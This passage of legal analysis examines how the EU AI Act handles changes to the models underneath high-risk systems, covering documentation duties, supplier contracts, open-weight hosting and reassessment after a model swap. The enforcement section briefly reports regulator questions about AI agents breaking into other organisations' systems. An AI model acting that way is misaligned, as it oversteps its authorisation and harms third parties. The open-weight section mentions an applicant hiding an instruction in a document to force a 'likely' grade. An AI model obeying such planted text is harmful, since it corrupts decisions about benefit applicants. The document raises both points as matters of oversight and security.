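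Even perfect documentation may not help when a model name starts pointing to a different model. Suppose Google had accurate, current documents for both models when it rerouted gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vendor that had asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had a correct description of a model that was no longer grading its applications. It would have had no reason to look at the document for Gemini 3.8 Flash unless it knew about the reroute.

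The documentation mostly does not cover changes to how a model is served. The form has a field for the hardware a customer needs, but under its instructions, companies that offer a model through an API enter "N/A". Anthropic could therefore move Claude to another kind of chip without changing that entry. The form also has no field for the numerical precision at which a hosted model runs.

Filters and hidden instructions raise a further problem because they may not be part of the "model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It found that the boundary between a model and a system was often ambiguous, which makes it hard to tell who has which duties. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also includes other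 components, such as an interface that processes inputs and outputs.

By that definition, a new filter would probably count as a change to the system around the model, so the duty to document the model would not cover it. The housing vendor could reply that it never has access to the model without that system. If a filter blocks applications that describe domestic violence, documentation that omits the filter does not give the vendor a good understanding of what it bought.

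### Does Article 53 require advance notice?

On a narrow reading, Article 53(1)(b) only requires a model provider to keep its documents current. Its verbs are "draw up", "keep up-to-date" and "make available", whereas the Act states duties to notify explicitly elsewhere. Article 52, for instance, requires a model provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for systemic risk. Article 53(1)(b) also refers to companies that "intend to integrate" a model, which fits a vendor choosing a model better than one that has used it for two years.

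The Code also supports the narrow reading. It contains no duty to warn system providers of a change, and the Commission has confirmed that the Code is adequate. The Commission says it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, so it would be surprising if it fined one for failing to give a warning that the Code does not mention. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

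Another argument against a general duty to give notice is that it would cover every routine serving change, so vendors would soon stop reading the notices.

The broad reading relies on the requirement that the documentation enable system providers "to comply with their obligations pursuant to this Regulation". For the housing vendor, these obligations will include keeping its system's accuracy consistent and reassessing the system after a substantial modification. Unless the vendor knows that a new version is coming, it cannot test that version before real applicants' files go through it, so even correct documentation is too late if it appears on the day of the change. Annex XII sets only a minimum, so the fact that it omits retirement dates does not prove that model providers may withhold them.

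Teichmann provides some support for this view. He argues that legal duties should follow control and foreseeability, among other things, and the model provider controls version changes and is the first to know about them. He also notes that system providers depend heavily on the quality and completeness of the documents they receive. But he is writing about the allocation of duties in general and does not argue for a right to advance notice. He quotes Article 53 as requiring documentation of "foreseeable unintended outcomes", a phrase that would help the vendor's case but does not appear in the official text.

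The narrow reading seems better on advance notice. The broad reading is more persuasive on a smaller point, that a model provider should correct its documentation as soon as a model name points to a different model. A document that is wrong for three months has not been kept up to date, even if the Code doesn't specify a deadline. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss either point. A vendor that needs guaranteed warning would be wise to get it in a contract, and Article 25 has rules on written agreements with suppliers.

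The Commission could also settle the matter itself by adding two lines to Annex XII, one requiring a retirement date and the other a log of changes to the model. Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments" through delegated acts, which do not require a full legislative procedure.

### Trade secrets

The duty to inform system providers is subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A model provider could probably refuse to explain how it compresses its weights or exactly how it trained an update. It would have more trouble arguing that the date of a change is a secret once the change has happened, because its customers are already receiving the new version's replies. It would have a stronger argument for withholding future dates, because a planned retirement can suggest to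 competitors when a successor will appear.

Article 53(7) requires anyone who obtains documentation under the article to treat it as confidential under Article 78. This weakens a model provider's case for withholding information altogether, because the vendor could not freely pass it on to a competitor. It may also make it harder for the city to get information, since Article 53 gives deployers no right to the documentation and the vendor may not be free to share everything it has received. The city could ask the vendor to report the model version and the date of each change, which are unlikely to be confidential.

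### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of some open-source models from both sets of documentation. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage. The published information should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and how to integrate it.

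The Commission interprets the exemption strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. A model that the developer offers only on its own paid platform does not qualify either. Developers who do qualify still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Some of the most capable open models probably exceed that threshold. If so, their developers must give system providers the same documentation as other model developers do.

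If the housing vendor downloads an exempt model and runs it on its own machines, the lack of a documentation duty may not matter much. The vendor has the published description, and the weights stay the same until the vendor replaces them. The vendor is worse off renting the same model from a hosting company. The developer has no duty to update documentation for the vendor, and the host probably has none under Article 53 either. According to the guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository remains its provider. Running a model at lower precision involves little or no training, so the host is unlikely to reach the one-third threshold. The host could therefore change how it runs the model in a way that alters the grades, without any company having to document the change.

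### Complaints, fines and enforcement so far

Under Article 89(2), a system provider can complain to the AI Office that a model provider has infringed the Act, but it must give reasons. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for system providers. The channel covers suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including inadequate technical documentation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Any person or organisation, including the city, can also use the AI Office's general complaint tool.

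Because it is uncertain whether the model provider must give advance notice, the housing vendor would have a weak complaint if it could show only that it had received no warning. It would have a stronger complaint if the documentation was still wrong after a change, or if the provider had refused to answer a question. It would also need evidence that something had changed, which the documentation is unlikely to provide.

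The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and require measures up to recalling the model from the market. When it sets a fine, the Commission may take into account whether the company adheres to the Code. Companies that have not signed the Code may face more requests for information, including about modifications to their models, so the Commission may learn more about updates from them than from signatories.

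A fine would not pay for the housing vendor's new tests, and a recall could cause the vendor serious trouble. On 11 September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would affect systems built on the model in the same way as a retirement, possibly with much less notice than the model provider promises in its own policy. The Commission declined to say at the time which model versions were available in the EU.

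As of early December 2026, the reported enforcement consists mainly of requests for information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies had received requests. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

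The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the Office did so because it considered the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. The questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of customers' use of the models.

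None of these reports mentions changes of model version or complaints from system providers, though Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects model providers to have their documentation ready. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A housing vendor's complaint about an outdated document may therefore have to wait while the office investigates agents that hack other companies.

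## Written agreements and other ways to keep a version fixed

A contract can give the housing vendor the advance warning that Article 53 probably does not guarantee. Article 25(4) of the AI Act already requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers on the help the suppliers will give. A vendor that cannot get the terms it needs can instead download a model and run it on its own machines, where no other company can change it.

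### What Article 25 requires

Article 25(4) covers companies that supply something a high-risk system uses or contains. The supplier and the system provider must specify "by written agreement" the information, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute adds "AI model" to the list of things supplied.

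It is debatable whether this addition widened the duty or only clarified it. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described a provisional agreement among parliamentary officials as extending the duty to providers of general-purpose models. But *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), already counted models among the "components" in the old text. It appeared in June, before the amendment became law. Either way, a model provider can no longer argue that a model is not on the list.

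Article 25(4) gives the vendor a better argument for advance notice than Article 53. The written agreement has to cover what this vendor needs for this system, which arguably includes time to test a new version, whereas all system providers can receive the same document under Article 53. However, Article 25(4) has no minimum list of what the agreement must contain, so a model provider could offer every customer the same standard annex, listing little more than the documents it already publishes. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share updates and patches "when they become available", which could mean on the day of the change.

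Article 25(2) deals with a different situation, in which someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. Suppose the housing office starts grading applications with Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. Microsoft, as the initial provider, would have to cooperate with the office. Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has listed what this includes where relevant:

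- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes, for example that the assistant often overlooks the second page of a scanned payslip
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Microsoft would have no such duty if it had clearly specified that Copilot is not to be changed into a high-risk system. It also might not be able to answer every question. As Schnurr points out, Copilot uses OpenAI's GPT model, and a company that sells an assistant may not have full information about the model inside it.

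The housing vendor cannot rely on Article 25(2), because it builds its own system and buys only a model. It could still copy that paragraph's list into its agreement under Article 25(4). It would have to add a clause on later changes, because neither paragraph mentions them.

The Commission plans to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to a list on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments exchange documents, but it had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026. The AI Office can also recommend voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. The sentence that allows this, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 25(4)*, still refers only to "tools, services, components or processes", though the AI Office could presumably treat an AI model as a component.

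### Fines for missing agreements

The July amendments added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the list in Article 99(4), which made them punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower, and the amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. If the housing vendor has an annual turnover of €4 million, it could be fined up to €120,000.

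Article 25(4) binds both the vendor and the model provider, so a national authority could in principle fine the vendor for a missing agreement even if the model provider had refused to sign one. The authority would presumably take the refusal into account.

The new entry may not cover cloud platforms that only sell access to another company's model. It covers "providers and operators", and such a platform may be neither. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market.

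It is also unclear how often an authority would use this power against a large model provider. The Commission's exclusive powers over model providers concern a different chapter of the Act, and the fines in Article 99 are mainly handled by national authorities. The authority that supervises the housing system, rather than the Commission, would therefore probably have to pursue a company such as OpenAI or Google.

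Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so for Annex III systems it applies from 2 December 2027. A vendor that uses the exemption for older systems may have no legal claim to an agreement until August 2030, and would have to rely on its bargaining power to get one before then.

### Direct agreements or a chain

If the housing vendor uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its contract is with Amazon, but Anthropic knows the most about the model. Schnurr compares two ways of getting Anthropic's information to the vendor. In the bilateral design, the vendor makes a separate agreement with each supplier, here Amazon and Anthropic. In the chain-based design, the vendor makes an agreement only with Amazon, which has to get the information from Anthropic and pass it on.

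Schnurr acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral design, because it mentions only agreements between the system provider and its suppliers. He prefers the chain for practical reasons. A vendor cannot sign an agreement with a company it does not know about, and a system made of several AI agents may draw on many models and web services, some of which it contacts only while running. A chain needs fewer agreements, builds on existing contracts and adapts more easily when a supplier changes. He also finds some support for the chain in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

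He concedes that the chain has a weakness. Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what Anthropic would owe Amazon, so the chain depends on the contract between those two companies. News of a fault can also be delayed. If Anthropic found a fault and Amazon took two weeks to tell the vendor, the system would go on grading applications in the meantime.

Schnurr also proposes two limits on who has duties under Article 25(4). The article would bind a supplier only if it has a direct contract with the system provider "concerning that system". Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, for example in their terms of service, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they knew about the use and had accepted it. Without such limits, he argues, rules designed for high-risk systems would spread through the market for digital services, and some suppliers might stop serving high-risk systems.

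That concern is reasonable for an online map that an AI agent happens to consult, but less convincing for the model that grades the applications. Schnurr himself suggests that a system provider should be able to ask for more information about inputs that contribute more to the system's risks, and most of the housing system's risks come from its model.

The proposed right to exclude high-risk use is also hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 25(2) expressly provides an exception for the initial provider, but Article 25(4) contains no such exception, even after Parliament and Council rewrote both paragraphs in July 2026. They also added models and fines, which suggests they wanted to bind model providers more firmly.

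The requirement of a direct contract has a better basis, because a written agreement between two companies is more or less a contract. But in the Bedrock example, it would mean that Anthropic owed the vendor nothing under Article 25(4), even though Anthropic can change the model. Even a vendor that buys directly from a model provider usually accepts standard terms that do not mention housing benefit. The model provider could then deny that the contract concerns the housing benefit system.

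Several of CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content, and its members also include regulators and universities. Microsoft sells access to models, so narrower duties would suit it, but the chain-based design would create more work for cloud platforms such as Microsoft's. The paper also includes the caveat that contracts have limits, because one side may have much more power and information than the other.

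### What standard terms leave open

Standard terms do not necessarily rule out high-risk use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing and essential government services. A caseworker reviews every application in the housing office, so the invented system would probably have been allowed. Under Schnurr's test, such a term would be weak evidence that OpenAI had excluded high-risk use, because it sets a condition for that use.

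A vendor that accepts the standard terms bears most of the risk of a change to the model, because model providers promise little more than a period of notice in their published retirement policies.

### Clauses for each kind of change

Schnurr distinguishes between information that a supplier sends unasked ("push") and information that a customer has to request ("pull"). He recommends push for updates, since the customer may not know there is an update to ask about. The model provider would have to keep a contact address for every customer with a high-risk system, which seems a modest burden because it already bills them.

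The table suggests clauses that the housing vendor could ask for. They do not come from the Act or from any published template.

| Change | Clause | Benefit to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a version | Six months' notice, starting only when the replacement is available for testing | The vendor can run both versions on the same applications |
| Alias moves to a newer version | A right to use a dated version instead, and notice before the alias moves | The vendor decides when to switch |
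| Different model behind a fixed name | No rerouting without consent; requests fail instead. Every reply states the exact version | The vendor never gets grades from a model it has not tested without knowing it |
| Serving change | A dated log of changes to precision, hardware, filters and hidden instructions; prompt notice of faults, with the share of requests affected | The vendor knows when to test again and which applications to recheck |

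When the notice period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. When Microsoft moved regional deployments to GPT-5.1, longer notice would not have helped an authority that had to keep its files in one region, because it could not test the new model there before the day of the switch. The vendor also needs test access under the conditions it will later use, including the same region and filters.

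Some of these clauses would be easy for the model provider to meet. It can return an error instead of rerouting a request, and it can log, for example, that number precision changed on 3 March without revealing how it compresses its weights. A promise to make no serving changes at all would be expensive, because many customers share the same machines. Most model providers would probably refuse it, or offer it only to customers who pay for reserved machines.

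The contract should also allow for emergencies. If a model provider discovers that a version leaks other customers' data, a sensible clause would let it act immediately instead of waiting six months, but require it to tell the vendor the same day. Schnurr recommends that agreements also cover cases where a supplier cannot or will not provide information. The vendor could ask for the right to terminate the contract, or for compensation for new tests.

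The vendor's contract with the city needs terms that match those it has with the model provider. If the provider gives the vendor 60 days' notice, the vendor cannot safely promise the city 90. The city may also want the right to switch the system off and have its caseworkers read the files unaided until the vendor has tested the new version.

A small vendor has little chance of negotiating all this with one of the largest technology companies. A national government that buys for hundreds of municipalities has a better chance, as does a cloud platform that wants public-sector customers. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations can prolong negotiations or make them fail. If the vendor can get only two things, the best choices are probably a log of changes and an error message instead of a reroute to another version.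 Both are easy to provide and reveal changes the vendor might otherwise never notice.

### The EU model clauses for public buyers

Public buyers can start from a template, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are non-binding, and a separate version exists for systems that are not high-risk, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The high-risk clauses govern the contract between the city and the vendor (the "supplier"). They do not require notice when another company changes the underlying model, or a period in which the old and new versions overlap.

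Some of the wording works against the city. The vendor must carry out a new conformity assessment when the system "is Substantially Modified by the Supplier". If Google reroutes a model name, the vendor could argue that it has modified nothing. The technical documentation likewise has to describe relevant changes "made by the Supplier". The city could fix both clauses by adding "or by any company whose model the system uses".

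Other clauses help the city more. The vendor must keep the system compliant, including in its accuracy, from delivery until the end of the contract, no matter who causes a change. If the vendor has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must correct the problem immediately and inform the city. The technical documentation must describe how the system uses third parties' pre-trained tools and on what contractual terms, so the city can find out how much notice the vendor gets from the model provider.

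The city may audit the vendor once per calendar year or in relation to any substantial modification. Its auditors can interview the vendor's staff and visit its premises, but the clauses give them no access to the model provider. The city pays for the auditor and reimburses the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the vendor has broken its obligations.

Unless the parties agree otherwise, the vendor cannot charge extra for work that the clauses require. It would therefore have to pay for the new tests each time the model changed. The model may be replaced two or three times during a four-year contract, so a careful vendor will include those costs in its original price.

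The usefulness of the accuracy clause depends on an annex that the template leaves blank. For this reason, Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public procurement law, calls the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity an "empty shell" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. In 2023, he had argued about the first version that only a few highly skilled buyers could fill in such annexes well, and that the others would end up accepting whatever standards or suppliers offered. He would prefer an independent authority to approve purchases of AI.

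His criticism is fair, but a city can fill this particular blank. It could write that the system must grade at least 90% of a fixed set of old applications correctly, and that the vendor must repeat the test after every change of model and show the city the results before the new version grades a real application. The city would need an experienced reviewer to mark the old applications, but not an AI expert.

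An alternative is SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which have separate headings for third-party suppliers, suspension and termination. Sanchez-Graells explains in *More model contractual AI clauses* that they come in two drafts, one favouring the supplier and the other the customer. These clauses too leave most of the detail to schedules without default wording.

### Running an open-weight model

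An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the housing vendor runs such a model on its own machines, the developer cannot retire that copy, move an alias or reroute the vendor's requests, so the vendor can keep the old version as long as it likes. If an applicant appeals, the vendor can rerun that version on the same file, provided it has also kept the software and settings.

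Serving changes still happen, because the vendor has to update its own servers, and an update might alter some grades by accident. But the vendor knows the date of each update, can test the system beforehand, and can go back to the previous set-up if the test goes badly.

Cost depends mainly on how much the vendor uses the machines. As an example with invented prices, suppose a hosted model costs €3 per million tokens and a server large enough for a good open-weight model costs €10 an hour to rent. If each application takes up 10,000 tokens, the city's 1,000 applications a month would cost €30 on the hosted model, while renting the server all month would cost about €7,300. This gap shows why small vendors prefer hosted models. The vendor could narrow it by collecting the day's applications and renting the server for one hour each working day, for about €210 a month. Caseworkers would then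 get the grades the next morning, which may be soon enough for housing benefit.

The vendor also takes over security, so it has to protect the server, update the software that runs the model, and watch for newly discovered weaknesses in the model itself. An applicant might, for instance, hide an instruction in a document telling the model to answer "likely". A model provider could train a newer version to ignore such tricks, but a frozen copy stays just as vulnerable. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle, so the vendor may eventually have to replace the version it wanted to keep.

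Documentation can also be less detailed, since Article 53 exempts some open-source models. Article 25(4) is stricter. Its exception for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose AI models, so on paper the developer of an open model must make a written agreement with the housing vendor.

This seems hard to put into practice, because the developer may not know who has downloaded the model, and a licence that applies equally to everyone is unlikely to specify what one housing vendor needs. On Schnurr's reading, the developer would have no duty without a direct contract about the system. That would be more practical but would make the Act's explicit reference to general-purpose models much less useful. A vendor that wants to be safe could choose a developer that sells support contracts.

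Open-weight models are often somewhat less capable than the best hosted ones. This matters less for grading applications than for harder tasks, and the vendor can measure the difference on its old applications. If the hosted model grades 90% of applications correctly and the open one 89%, the vendor might reasonably accept 10 more wrong grades a month in return for control over changes. The trade would look much worse if the open model got only 80% right, because caseworkers would have to catch 200 wrong grades a month instead of 100.

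As a compromise, a vendor can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can still change how it runs the model, so the vendor needs the clause on serving changes. But if the host withdraws the model or raises its prices, the vendor can move the same weights to another host. This may be the best choice for a small vendor, as long as the model is accurate enough.

### Security of supply

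Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. These must cover, among other things, resource management, "including security-of-supply related measures". The Act does not define these measures. For a system built on a hosted model, they should at least cover what happens if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. A notice clause cannot prevent this, because the model provider might withdraw a version for safety reasons, go bankrupt or have to obey a recall by the Commission.

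The housing vendor could choose a backup model in advance, preferably from another company, and test it on the same past applications. A sudden switch could still change some applicants' grades, because two models that each got 90% right could make their mistakes on different applications. The vendor would also have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed, and its conformity assessment would need to cover the backup.

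For some systems, the better backup is to work without AI for a while. The housing office could read 1,000 files a month without grades if it had enough trained staff, although decisions would take longer. This becomes harder if the office cuts jobs because the system saves time. A city that plans to rely on its caseworkers in an emergency has to keep enough of them and let them grade some files unaided so they stay in practice.

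The amended Article 17 makes the quality management system proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, so a small vendor can do less, but it must still ensure the required level of protection. A vendor with ten employees might need only a short written plan, a tested backup model and the phone number of someone at the housing office who can switch the system off.

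## When a new model version requires a new conformity assessment

Before the housing vendor switches to a backup model or a newer version, it has to decide whether the switch is a substantial modification. If it is, the modified system counts as a new one, and Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment. Otherwise the vendor can update its documents and continue without a new assessment. The vendor assesses its own system, so it would not have to wait for an outside body, but it would have to check the system against the Act's requirements again and sign a new declaration that the system meets them.

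### The parts of the definition

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system already on the market or in use that the provider had not "foreseen or planned" in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Replacing the model changes the system, even if the vendor edits only the line of code that names the model. Recital 97 describes AI models as essential components of AI systems, and in the housing system the model does the grading. The system should also count as changed when the model provider points the old name at another model and the vendor edits nothing.

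It is less clear what a vendor must do to have "foreseen" a change. Suppose the housing vendor's assessment includes the sentence "We may use newer model versions from time to time." The vendor has foreseen that the model will change, but not how the change will affect the grades. If that sentence were enough, any vendor could include it and avoid a new assessment when the model changes. A vendor that uses an alias is in a similar position, because it knows the alias will eventually point to a different model but not which one.

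The hardest question is whether a change "affects" compliance. On the narrowest reading, it does so only if the system no longer meets a requirement. On the broadest reading, every new model version affects compliance, because the vendor's evidence comes from tests with the old one. Recital 128 tends to support the broad reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A new model seems at least as significant. But the broad reading could require a new assessment after many routine updates. A sensible middle reading is that a change affects compliance if it noticeably shifts the system's performance or risks. On any of these readings, the vendor has to test the new version to find out what has changed.

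A new model does not alter the intended purpose, though the vendor may be tempted to add functions if the model is more capable. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) assumes that moving from one use listed in Annex III to another is a substantial modification. On that assumption, the housing vendor's system would need a new assessment if the vendor offered it for asylum applications. He finds it less clear whether expanding the purpose within one listed use, for example from housing benefit to heating allowances, is also substantial.

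The table applies the definition to invented results. In the first four cases, the vendor had not planned the change in its original assessment.

| What happens when the vendor replaces the model | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at 90%, with similar results for all groups of applicants | Probably not, except on the broadest reading |
| Accuracy falls from 90% to 84% | Yes |
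| Accuracy rises to 93% overall but falls from 88% to 79% for self-employed applicants | Probably, because one group now gets many more wrong grades |
| Accuracy stays at 90%, and the vendor adds a function that calculates how much benefit to pay | Probably, because the vendor assessed the system only for grading eligibility |
| The original assessment covered this version, which passes the planned tests | No |

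### The product rules behind the definition

The concept comes from EU product law, which also covers goods such as toys and lifts. The Commission explains that law in a non-binding guide from 2022, known as the Blue Guide. According to Schnurr, the guide treats a modified product as new if it meets three criteria:

- the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
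- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased
- someone makes the product available or puts it into service

The second criterion would spare a vendor a new assessment if its new model is better for everyone, because the risk has not increased. The AI Act requires one whenever compliance is "affected", which could include an improvement. The Blue Guide's approach seems better here, since needing a new assessment for every improvement gives vendors a reason to keep a worse model. The Act is also stricter on the third criterion. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if only the existing customer goes on using the system, so the vendor cannot avoid one by arguing that it has sold nothing new.

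Under the Blue Guide, the provider also need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. The housing vendor would have to measure accuracy and bias again but could probably reuse its checks on how caseworkers log in. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, which would cover most changes to how the model is served.

### CERRE's case of a replaced model

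Schnurr discusses a case close to the housing example. A retailer buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants, and the vendor then replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the predictions. He doesn't say whether this is a substantial modification. In his view, that depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update, or whether the exception for learning systems covers it.

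Vendors therefore have what Schnurr calls a "strategic choice" about how broadly to define the first assessment. If the housing vendor assesses a single dated version, it has less work before the first sale but may have to repeat the assessment whenever the model provider retires a version. If it assesses three candidate models, it does more work at first but can later switch between them quickly.

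In another variant, the retailer's staff use settings that the vendor provides to adjust the ranking weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The risks may change even though the code and the model stay the same. A housing office could do something similar by changing how much evidence an application needs to be graded "likely".

Schnurr proposes that official guidance should classify changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation that uses it. This would help with changes to how a model is served. For example, a filter that blocks applications describing domestic violence does not change the model, but it may affect compliance more than a new model version does.

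He also worries about small changes that add up. Suppose the housing vendor replaces the model three times and loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy each time. Each loss is small, but together they lower the system's accuracy from 90% to 85.5%. Schnurr suggests the AI Office could consider a periodic check on whether a series of updates has become substantial, though he warns this would add to providers' work. A less burdensome safeguard would be to compare each new version with the results of the last full assessment rather than with the previous version.

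These are proposals for the guidelines on substantial modification that Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) announced that the Commission would develop guidance on many practical issues during the year. In June, Schnurr still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and no draft appears to have come out by early December.

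Technical standards would also help, because they could make "compliance" measurable. But only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The Blue Guide's criteria may change too, because the EU is revising the product law they are based on.

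The city has to make a similar judgement, because it must update its assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights if relevant elements change during use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission published a draft template for this assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. A new model that grades one group of applicants less accurately would seem to be a relevant change, but the city can act on it only if the vendor reports it.

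### When an updated system is still the same system

Under the AI Act, the need for a new conformity assessment depends in effect on whether an updated system is still the one that the provider assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies a theory of the identity of human-made objects to the Act. On this theory, an object's identity depends on what it is for and what counts as working properly, so it can remain the same object after its parts are replaced.

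For Ferrario, an AI system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, "trustworthiness profile" and "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. The level is a single measure of how well the system meets those commitments. A housing system that grades the same applications, under the same commitments and equally well, would remain the same system even with an entirely different model.

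Ferrario's main example is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, its provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The provider insists that it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians want a new assessment. Ferrario's criteria support the clinicians, because the new fairness constraints and explanations alter the commitments regardless of accuracy. They would not if the provider had planned the changes in advance and the overall level had held up.

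This is a useful correction to a vendor that looks only at its 90%. But the single measure of trustworthiness can offset a fall in one quality with a gain in another, whereas the Act's requirements apply separately. If a new model explains its grades better but makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants, a good overall score should not be enough. Taken literally, the requirement of equal levels would also mean that a system that had only improved counted as a new one.

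Ferrario argues that the Act gives even less help in deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose the housing vendor serves one city through Amazon and another through Microsoft, and only Microsoft has retired the old model version. On Ferrario's criteria, the vendor could use the same test results for both cities only if both installations had the same function, commitments and level of performance. He recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely enough to test and report trustworthiness in a standard form. He presents the work as a conceptual aid, not a validated way to comply.

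### Planned changes and systems that learn

Article 43(4) contains an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

The housing system does not learn in the sense of Recital 128, which describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. The model's weights stay the same however many applications it processes. The system gets a newer version only when the model provider has trained one elsewhere and someone switches to it. It would be a strained reading to say that the model "continues to learn" through the provider's training, though a vendor could argue this.

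The vendor may not need the exception for learning systems, however, because the definition of substantial modification, which applies to every high-risk system, already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The main objection is that this reading makes the exception superfluous. One answer is that a learning system changes without anyone deciding on each step, so the legislators needed a rule on what counts as planning. Schnurr's discussion of the replaced model also supports this reading, because he mentions anticipated changes and the exception for learning systems as separate possibilities.

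The better view is therefore that Article 3(23), not the exception, allows a planned move to a new model version without a new assessment. The vendor would still be wise to describe the move in as much detail as the exception requires, because a national authority might take the stricter view.

A plan for a model that already exists is fairly easy to defend, because the vendor can test that model during the initial assessment. Planning for an unreleased model is harder, because the vendor cannot describe how it will perform. The vendor can only set out how it will test the model and which results it will accept. It is uncertain whether this is enough, but firm limits give the vendor a reasonable argument that it foresaw the change, because any version outside those limits would still need a new assessment.

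### What a change plan would contain

Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of the technical documentation. Point 2(f) requires, where applicable, a detailed description of planned changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires dated and signed test reports, including for those changes. The annex doesn't prescribe a format. The housing vendor's plan might look like this, again with invented numbers:

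| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | A newer version from the same model provider, or the named backup model |
| What must stay the same | The three grades, the benefit rules in the instructions, and the caseworker's decision |
| Test | 2,000 old applications with known correct grades, including at least 200 from self-employed people |
| Limits | At least 90% correct overall, and no group more than 5 percentage points below its result in the initial assessment |
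| If the new version fails | Keep the old version; if it is no longer available, switch the system off |
| Records | Exact version names, the date of the switch, the results, and the name of the person who approved it |

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, using a template the Commission must establish. The July 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-cap companies. The vendor should probably still write a full change plan, because it may later have to prove what it had foreseen.

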